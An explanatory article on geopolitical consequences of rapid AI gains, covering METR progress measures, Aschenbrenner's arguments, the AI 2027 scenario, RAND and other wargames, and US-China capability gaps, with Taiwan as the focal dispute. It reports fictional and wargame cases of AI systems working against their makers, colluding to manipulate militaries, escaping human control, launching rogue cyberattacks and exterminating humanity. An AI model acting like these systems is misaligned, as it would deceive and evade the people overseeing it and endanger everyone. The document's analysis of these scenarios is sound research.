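# Geopolitical consequences of rapid AI capability gains, including coercive bargaining over Taiwan

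## Fast AI progress, great-power rivalry and Taiwan: the background

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a subject of great-power politics because some analysts expect it to improve so fast that one state could gain a large advantage over another within months or a few years. They mostly have in mind the United States and China, which already compete over trade, technology and military position in East Asia. One of the two countries' oldest disputes is over Taiwan, a self-governing island of 23 million people that China claims and whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The question is whether a sudden lead in AI would let one side coerce the other, especially over Taiwan, and whether fear of such a lead might push a government to act before the lead existed.

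Nobody has yet observed a shift of power of this kind. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes its method as "informed speculation". That label fits much of the literature, which reasons from written scenarios, crisis exercises, military history and bargaining theory.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

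Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, but definitions vary. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, published by the American research organisation RAND, describe it as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI's definition is more demanding, requiring a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, sort definitions by the milestone each implies. The narrowest requires only that AI match people at AI research. Broader ones require it to match them at science in general, then at all cognitive work in the economy, and the most demanding adds physical work through robots.

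Different AI milestones have different implications for national power. A system that could run an AI laboratory might at first be of little use in a shipyard, so a government that learned a rival had "AGI" would need to know which milestone the rival had reached.

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Negele and colleagues find that definitions of superintelligence are even sparser and less concrete than definitions of AGI.

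An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. Each generation of models helps to build the next, so the next arrives sooner and does a larger share of the research. Many writers call this process recursive self-improvement, though some, including The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reserve that phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Estimates of the effect vary widely. Negele and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Davidson and Houlden, who give a 40 per cent chance that automated research would compress three years of progress into four months. They also cite 2024 interviews with eight leading AI researchers, who disagreed substantially about timing and speed but generally accepted that AI could in theory take over the core engineering tasks.

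### The pace of AI at the end of 2026

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also completed and measures each task's length by how long people took. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In late 2025 Negele and colleagues reported that this horizon was doubling every seven months, slightly more than a threefold gain each year. Newsroom America, in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives a doubling time of four months, an eightfold gain each year.

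The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizon of any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that progressing from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

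In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI likewise finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models on the results automatically.

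A more direct sign of an intelligence explosion would be faster research inside an AI company, and METR spent 11 weeks looking for one at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Scores on a composite of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reported. METR estimated more broadly that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR credited roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders cannot check that attribution, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Staff who used the most capable internal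 model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, yet measured progress was only about twice as fast. Either they overrate the help or much of the labour they save does not lead to better models.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes data of this sort from OpenAI and Google as proof that benchmark trends mislead. He argues that real research is messier than a test, that the research tasks AI can finish are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that this gap widened between June and October.

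Naam's objection is a valid reason for caution about extrapolating, but it does not cast doubt on the doubling at OpenAI in seven months. At the end of 2026, progress is fast on tasks where a machine can verify the answer, but much less certain in work that depends on judgement, which probably includes much of what a general staff or a foreign ministry would want from AI.

Forecasts of AGI spread over decades. Negele and colleagues report in their review that leaders of AI companies expect it within roughly two to five years, though these leaders have commercial reasons for optimism. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 25 per cent chance of a comparable milestone by the early 2030s and 50 per cent by the 2040s. In late 2024, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by 2031. A 2023 Epoch AI review that combined formal models of AI progress produced a median between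 2080 and 2090. Negele and colleagues consider 2030 to 2040 plausible, with some chance of an earlier date, but they acknowledge that AGI may need several conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. Their review ends in November 2025, before METR's work at Anthropic.

### Taiwan's position

The People's Republic of China regards Taiwan as an inseparable part of the country. The island's government descends from the Republic of China, whose leaders moved there when the Communists founded the People's Republic on the mainland in 1949. Rebecca Lissner and Mira Rapp-Hooper recount US policy towards Taiwan in a Foreign Affairs essay, which Fakti.bg carried as *A Recipe for Disaster in Taiwan*. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954 and ended the alliance on 1 January 1979, when it recognised the government in Beijing. Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations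 Act, which still obliges the United States to provide the island with defensive weapons.

The United States has long declined to say whether its forces would fight for Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Recent presidents have strained this policy in opposite directions. Joe Biden said publicly that his administration would defend the island. Donald Trump called Taiwan a good bargaining chip with Beijing in May 2026 (by some accounts he meant the arms sales to Taiwan), and he has said that he does not want American troops to travel 9,500 miles to fight. His Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, told the Senate that policy had not changed. *Taiwan needs US weapons for self-defense as threat from China grows* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Taiwan's envoy in Washington said the same in June, while a $14 billion arms package remained unresolved after Trump discussed it with the Chinese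 leader, Xi Jinping.

The Chinese scholars Guan Chenglong and Yuan Zheng argue that Trump keeps US policy on Taiwan ambiguous because it helps him bargain with Beijing, and they read his policy as a prelude to abandoning the island. Their article, which RTP summarised in *Académicos chineses veem política de Trump como "prelúdio de abandono" de Taiwan*, appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, but their view may not be Xi's.

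Taiwan matters to the AI industry because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced chips on which American AI firms depend. Those chips are the core of compute, the hardware that trains and runs AI models. According to Glavcom's summary, *Чи готовий Трамп пожертвувати Тайванем заради угоди з Китаєм?*, Bloomberg estimates that losing access to Taiwan's semiconductors could cut annual American GDP by more than 3 per cent, and that replacing the island as the world's chipmaking centre would take at least a decade.

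### Threats and nuclear forces

Three terms from strategic theory recur in the debate. Deterrence means using threats to keep a rival from doing something, such as invading Taiwan. Compellence means using threats to make a rival do something or give something up. An example would be China threatening to close Taiwan's ports until Taipei agreed to talks on unification. Second-strike capability is the ability of a country's nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate.

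In an essay for the Brookings Institution, which UDN summarised in *美智庫：美未來應記取川普教訓 強化對台號訊可信度*, Ryan Hass writes that deterrence depends on military strength, intent and the rival's perception. He worries about all three, since the United States has moved large forces from East Asia to the Middle East while its president casts doubt on his own commitment. A lead in AI could quickly change one side's military strength. Its effect on intent and perception is harder to predict, because the other side would have to notice the lead, believe in it and expect the leading side to use it.

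### The argument in five claims

The case that fast AI progress endangers peace between the great powers, and Taiwan in particular, comes down to five claims.

1. Fast progress opens a large gap between rivals. A lag of one year means little when a technology improves slowly. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, a country one year behind has systems that manage tasks only an eighth as long as the leader's, and an intelligence explosion would stretch the difference further.
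2. The gap becomes military and economic power. Automated labour and research speed up the leader's growth, and its armed forces gain weapons, planning and logistics that the rival cannot match in time.
3. That power lets the leader coerce even a nuclear-armed rival. The leader might learn to find, disable or intercept the rival's nuclear forces, or its other advantages might weigh so heavily that the rival gives way on lesser matters rather than threaten nuclear war.
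4. A state that foresees this acts early. It cannot rely on a stronger rival's promise of restraint, so it races to catch up, restricts exports, sabotages the rival's AI projects or, at the extreme, goes to war while it still has a chance.
5. Taiwan is where these pressures are most likely to meet. Beijing claims the island, Washington may or may not fight for it, and both have a stake in who receives its chips.

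A critic may accept some of these claims and reject others. CNAS assumes that AGI will arrive but denies that the first state to build it would automatically dominate, because that state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and influence at a tolerable cost, which could sometimes prove unworkable. A strategist may accept that the leading state would have a richer economy and a better army, yet hold that a few dozen surviving missiles would protect the weaker side from the worst demands. Negele and colleagues point out that preventive war has been rare and that frightened governments might choose diplomacy. Hass sees tension across the Taiwan Strait as a political problem with a military component. In his view, a crisis would depend heavily on whether Beijing and Taipei still saw a peaceful way to settle their differences, with or without a breakthrough in AI.

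The claim about early action differs somewhat from the others because it requires only that leaders believe power will shift. A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead has the same motive for sabotage whether or not it is right. The available evidence does little to prevent mistaken expectations because, without espionage, an official in Beijing who wants to know how fast Anthropic is moving must work from the same redacted METR report as everyone else.

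## What the written scenarios and crisis exercises say

Analysts have to invent situations to study how a government might behave towards a rival with a commanding lead in AI. Some write a scenario, a story about the future with dates, actors and events. Others run a tabletop exercise, in which players act as officials and talk through an invented crisis with a facilitator. Military wargames of an invasion of Taiwan, which model ships, aircraft and missiles, are an older method.

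Writing a scenario can test whether a chain of events is coherent. If Beijing learns of a secret American breakthrough, the writer must explain how, and readers can judge whether they believe the explanation. But a scenario does not give a probability, and each added detail makes the story less likely, though more vivid. If ten events must happen in sequence and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening.

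Exercises can show what informed people worry about when they have to choose, and where they disagree even with the same facts. They provide no evidence about how often such a crisis would occur, because the designers decide in advance that it happens.

### Aschenbrenner's case for decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that states with superintelligence would completely dominate states without it, and that a lead of one to three years could be enough.

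His main reason is that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, that could produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than ten years. He also thinks that once AI can run robots well enough to replace manual labour, the leader's economy could grow by tens of per cent a year and produce missile interceptors by the million and drones by the billion.

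Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

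The Gulf War is good evidence that better weapons can outweigh numbers, but weaker evidence that a lead in AI could. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already bought its weapons in quantity and trained with them for years. A country with a lead in AI would still have to design, test and manufacture new weapons, and learn to use them, before its rival caught up. Aschenbrenner's answer is the robot factories, so his military conclusion depends on his economic one.

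Aschenbrenner thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the weaker side. Better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage its forces, and mass-produced interceptors would stop whatever it managed to launch. He considers it plausible that a lead of mere months would be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid, perhaps through hacking that shut down the rival's armed forces, or through small drone swarms and new biological weapons. That version requires far fewer factories but depends heavily on what hacking can achieve. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or all the frictions that could slow things down.

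He does not assume that the United States will lead. China can already make chips good enough for the purpose, he writes, and over the previous decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American laboratories. He wants the United States to secure those laboratories and hold a lead long enough to use some of it for work on safety. He considers a treaty fanciful because either side could break out of it too easily. A Chinese leader persuaded by this would have a strong motive to interfere before the American lead grew.

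### The geopolitics of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows such a race month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they discarded many drafts before they had one they found plausible. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field, and a fictional Chinese rival called DeepCent tries to catch up.

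In the story, China's weakness is computing power. In mid-2026 it has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, its own chips are about three years behind the best, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by six months. The Chinese leader responds by combining the country's AI research into one national effort, with a huge data centre at a nuclear power station. Some Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips.

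In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both governments then move forces around Taiwan to show they are serious.

In the scenario AI 2027, AI systems dominate the research at OpenBrain by August 2027, and officials in Washington ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. AI has made American research 25 times as fast and Chinese research ten times as fast. China is two months behind, but it expects the gap to grow because it has 10 per cent of the world's compute, while American companies have 70 per cent. The White House tightens export controls and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Some strategists want to build a system of deterrence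 on this kind of threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In Beijing, hawks urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. Chinese diplomats raise arms control with Washington, without success. American officials have also considered a treaty, and know that large data centres are hard to hide from inspectors, but they would rather extend their lead.

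In October a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against its makers. The United States could slow down without falling behind if it sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, but both ideas seem extreme to the people in charge. A joint committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using the AI, and the scenario then splits into two endings.

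In the race ending, the committee carries on. By November, China is three months behind. Its leader understands that the United States could soon bring down his government and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The president refuses because the United States is winning. During 2028, each country's AI persuades its own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm rapidly. In 2029, they agree to stop and to replace their AIs with a shared successor. But the two AIs have arranged this deal for their own benefit, and in 2030 the successor exterminates humanity.

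In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way. The president has OpenBrain take over most of its American competitors' computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. According to a summary by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, the United States then builds a superintelligence that serves a small committee of executives and officials. China's AI also becomes superintelligent, but it is weaker and does not share its makers' goals. The United States gives that AI resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

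The AI Futures Project concludes that a race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, explains the reasoning in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If China saw that it would reach superintelligence three months after the United States, it might have to choose between giving up and doing something dramatic, such as striking American data centres. At best, he thinks, this danger would give both sides an opening for a deal.

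The race ending of AI 2027 does not fully support this reasoning. Beijing has a motive to attack Taiwan, months of warning and a faction that wants to do it, yet no attack comes, and Taiwan drops out of the story after August 2027. AI 2027 does not explain what restrains that faction. It clearly explains why a losing side might move against Taiwan but offers little help in judging whether it would.

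*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, criticizes most AI forecasts for assuming that any conflict over Taiwan will be largely about AI. China is already building landing barges and rehearsing amphibious landings with civilian ferries, and a war could start before either government takes AGI seriously. Such a war would disrupt the supply of chips on which the race in *AI 2027* depends.

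The politics also depend on the speed of events, which the authors are unsure about. In a passage that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they call the pace of 2027 roughly their median guess and say it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, a year of AI progress would take five years, long enough for China to improve its chips or for a blockade to leave American data centres short of new ones. At five times the speed, it would take about ten weeks, and China might not have time to assemble an invasion fleet.

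In the scenario, AI raises the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50 per cent in early 2026 and doubles or triples it by January 2027. METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which is close enough to keep the technical premise plausible. The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo and colleagues use a different measure, which compares research with and without AI and counts only better algorithms. It also does not test the scenario's diplomacy or troop movements, which take place in 2027 and later.

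### RAND's five problems and eight futures

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, published by Mitre and Predd at RAND in 2025, lists dangers for governments to prepare for rather than committing to one scenario. AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", a sudden breakthrough that gives its owner a decisive military edge. It might shift national power more broadly, through the economy and society. It might enable people without expert training to make weapons of mass destruction, or act on its own in ways its makers did not intend. The pursuit of AGI might also make the world unstable.

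Instability could begin before AGI exists. Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that governments' perceptions could become as important as the technology, especially whether they think AGI is feasible and whether they expect an advantage from getting it first. He compared the competition to the nuclear arms race and warned that seeking superiority to deter a conflict might instead provoke one.

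The wonder weapon remains a hypothesis. RAND advises the government to look for possible pathways to one and let military personnel experiment with AI, which suggests that nobody has found a convincing route yet. The political scientist James Fearon has since written a reply to the list.

RAND researchers also interviewed 26 experts and wrote eight scenarios for AGI and world order. Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "Cold War 2", development is decentralised and AGI strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt development.

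These futures show that Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both assume that only a few projects will be near the front and that their secrets are worth stealing. If knowledge of how to build AGI spread quickly, a leader might not keep its advantage long enough to use it, and the argument for coercion would fail at its first step. A reader who has seen only one story may not think to ask how fast the knowledge would spread, a question that an expert interview cannot settle.

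### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's largest effort in this field is a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, staff present options, and the players recommend what the president should do. Rich Girven, of RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. He gave a total of more than 1,400 player hours, which at two hours a run means about 13 players each time. In *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

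*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. RAND wrote the scenario's two shocks in advance. First, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company crosses a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI and asks for government support.

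Before they could choose a response, the players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to make such judgements quickly. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a chance to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

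The players disagreed about how to respond to China. Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even though it would mean cutting short the government's usual procedures. The size of the advantage players expected also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China in a crisis. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, because they meant different things by AGI.

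This is the most informative result from the exercises because every player worked from the same script. The script left open whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, and how far players would go depended largely on what they believed about that. This is direct but modest support for the claim that a government might act early because of what it expects. However, the exercises don't show how Beijing would have responded, because every player was on the US side.

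Another report in the *Infinite Potential* series (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In RAND's script, rogue AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack, and the players had to judge who was behind it. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they made rapid attribution a priority. Many also thought that the United States currently lacked the means to respond to such an attack. If something similar happened while forces were gathering around Taiwan, Washington might retaliate against Beijing for an attack that Beijing had not ordered.

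### Exercises with an opponent

In TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025), Billy Perrigo describes a session of the game Intelligence Rising that he watched in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Teams compete against each other in the game. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

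The players chose only the export ban. The moderator supplied the link between a chip cut-off and an invasion, so the session is not evidence that the link exists. The link is not obvious either, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 without provoking an invasion, although a complete cut-off would be harsher. The designers also chose the technology tree, which put human-level AI within reach by 2027. Perrigo points out that the non-profit behind the game believes very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and that it has built this belief into the rules.

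The mistrust in the game came from the players. Each team doubted the others' intentions and invested in making its AI more capable, while safety research went unfunded. In 2027 one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity. Perrigo reports no invasion of Taiwan before then. The game gives some support to the idea that rivals who fear each other will take risks with safety. But although the moderator had told the players about the danger, they had little to lose by ignoring it.

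The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, used an AI agent to play the Chinese side in an exercise on 21 July 2026. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the American side, in a scenario that began in the summer of 2027. ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game*, a digest of press coverage, describes a crisis over Taiwan in which Chinese hackers disrupted American ports, railways and airports.

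Elected politicians are unusually relevant players because some of them might have to vote on a real crisis. The simulated opponent's behavior is harder to trust. An agent that has learned from China's past operations will tend to repeat their pattern, but China carried out those operations in peacetime, so they are a poor guide to what Beijing would do if it believed it was about to lose a race to superintelligence.

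The American government has run its own exercises. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began a planning process for AGI in 2022. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves to see how a race might unfold. The details remain classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

### How much weight they can bear

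Four or six runs are too few to estimate how often officials would make a given choice. If none of six groups recommended an attack, up to 39 per cent of possible American cabinets could still recommend one, at a 95 per cent confidence bound, even if the groups were a random sample of those cabinets. With four groups, the figure rises to 53 per cent. RAND's bigger totals combine runs of different scenarios, so they do little to narrow these margins. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Even with ten runs, the bound would be 26 per cent if no group made a given choice.

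The groups are not a random sample either, since people who agree to spend two hours on an AGI crisis probably take AGI more seriously than their colleagues do. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions with more suitable players. Each had 15 to 20 senior officials act as cabinet members, but the crisis involved criminals exploiting an AI model, not a rival power. In any exercise, players also don't face the real consequences of recommending a reckless policy.

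Designers also need to force a decision within two hours, so they write acute crises. Real AI progress might reach officials as disputed reports over several years, during which the easiest choice would be to wait. Exercises seldom test that choice fairly. Many also assume capabilities that sceptics doubt. Players in Robot Insurgency cannot object that rogue agents would fail to mount a worldwide attack, because the attack has already happened. Two Moonshots handles this better because its players could question what China and the American company claimed.

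Agreement between the scenarios and the exercises is weaker evidence than it seems. *AI 2027* lists wargames among the sources that informed it, and the designers of Intelligence Rising share its view that dangerous AI may be only a few years away. When a story and a game both end in a reckless race, it may be because their creators already held similar beliefs.

Designers usually reply that they are not trying to predict anything. Girven says the RAND series is meant to help governments prepare by finding out which decisions, plans and capabilities they would need. That is a fair defence of findings such as the need to check a company's claim to have built AGI, which would be useful in many possible futures. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank that held a scenario exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in 2025, made stronger recommendations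 on less evidence. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes its findings as preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately to assess and address the most challenging scenarios.

The same defence does not cover Aschenbrenner, who makes a forecast, and only partly covers *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* admits that much of its story is guesswork, but it begins with a prediction that superhuman AI will have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution. Ross Gruetzemacher, the moderator of Intelligence Rising, told TIME that he wanted players to leave with a more visceral sense of how fast things can go wrong. If he succeeds, some officials will enter a real dispute with China already expecting a race, and Two Moonshots suggests that such expectations affect what they recommend.

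## From a lead in AI to a lead in national power

The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. The most extreme form is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. By his 2014 definition, quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

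In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reserves the term "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a state that could achieve its aims with negligible losses. A state with a merely decisive advantage would almost certainly prevail over any rival, but it might lose cities to missiles it had failed to destroy. Its leaders might decide that Taiwan, or any other goal, was not worth that loss.

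News reports about who is ahead in AI usually concern a much smaller lead than one in national power. A lead in time is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. A lead in capability is how much better the leader's systems are on a given date. A lead in deployed power is an advantage in what a country has built and put to use, such as weapons, factories and trained units. An American company could be eight months ahead with a much better model while the American armed forces still ran older software than China's.

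### How months become multiples

If capability doubles every d months and the follower is on the same growth curve L months behind, the leader's capability is always 2^(L/d) times the follower's.

| Doubling time (d) | Four-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 to 1 | 1.59 to 1 |
| 6 months | 1.59 to 1 | 2.52 to 1 |
| 4 months | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 months | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
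| 1 month | 16 to 1 | 256 to 1 |

The bottom rows describe an intelligence explosion. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, treats recent software progress as equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. Drawing on work by Eth and Davidson, he considers it plausible that automated research would cut the doubling time to one or two months. The same eight-month lead would then give the leader an advantage in effective computing power of between 16 to 1 and 256 to 1, up from about 2.5 to 1.

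The formula treats the lag as fixed, but it might grow if the leader's AI does the research, or shrink if the follower copies well. The formula also holds only while progress continues. If the technology hit a plateau, the follower would reach it L months later and the ratio would fall back to one. So a very fast explosion could produce an enormous lead that lasted only months, unless the leader used those months to build or destroy something that mattered afterwards.

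Capability also has no natural unit. METR's time horizon doubles every four months, so an eight-month lag is a ratio of 4 to 1. American government testers found a similar lag for a Chinese model in spring 2026, but on their scale the best American model had roughly 13 times the Chinese model's odds of solving a given task. Neither ratio can be converted into ships sunk or missiles intercepted. The formula also leaves out how many copies of a model each country can run. A country with the better model but few chips might get less work done than its rival.

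### The gap between the United States and China

Most estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, puts the lag at up to nine months and points to export controls and a crackdown on copying.

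The best documented test is by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI used a method from school exam design to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report. On CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tasks, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

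CAISI, as an American agency, may have an interest in finding that China is behind, but it fixed its set of tests before it saw the results. DeepSeek's own technical paper, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, also puts the company's model behind the best, by three to six months.

Other analysts see almost no gap between American and Chinese models. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were 3 per cent behind in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

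Estimates of a 3 per cent gap and an eight-month gap can both be correct, because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test, but it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on the harder task of rewriting software in another programming language. Hard tasks probably matter more for national power, so the estimates in months are the better guide.

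All these comparisons cover released models. A company's best internal system may be well ahead of anything it sells, and the internal system would drive any intelligence explosion. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the real gap may be widening because American companies already use AI to develop their next models.

The gap in compute is much larger, though the figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 33 times as much computation as training Qwen3-Max, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but it labels its estimates speculative. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, but those figures exclude Chinese state funding. *AI 2027* also gives compute shares, but they are assumptions in a fictional scenario.

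So far the extra computation has improved models less than one might expect. In July 2025 Alibaba released a smaller Qwen3 model that used roughly a hundredth of Grok 4's training computation and scored about two points below it on Epoch's index, within the margin of error. But compute also determines how many copies of a finished model a country can run, and a shortage would hurt more there. Delaney notes that China might fail to compete even if it had the same models as the United States.

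### How followers catch up

A company can train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. American critics accuse Chinese companies of doing this, and The Business Times reports that Chinese models face growing scrutiny and possible bans in the United States as a result. Spies can also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Delaney argues that a large gap in capability might never open if China could still do that late in an intelligence explosion.

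Some developers publish their models' weights. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. A government with no AI laboratory of its own could therefore run a system about four months behind the best public models, provided it had the chips. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, which now works against the United States. The Next Web reports that the flow of AI talent into the country has dropped by 89 per cent.

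Most of these routes depend on leading companies selling access, publishing and hiring widely. If Washington stopped companies from releasing their best models or selling access to them, distillation and open release would no longer help the follower, and espionage would matter much more. A government that wanted to turn a lead of months into a lasting one would probably have to do this, and its rival would notice when the releases stopped.

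The number of competitors also matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. With so many laboratories working on the same problems, China could lose its best one and still have others close behind.

### Five ways AGI could shift power

CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and the political effects that follow. It describes limits on each mechanism, and all five require AGI to do valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives.

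Forecasters disagree about how much growth to expect. A RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could raise an economy's annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. Sustained for 20 years, that would make the economy roughly twice as large as it would otherwise be. This would add a great deal of power, but a rival would have two decades to respond. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series, Aschenbrenner expects the leaders to vastly outgrow everyone else within ten years at most.

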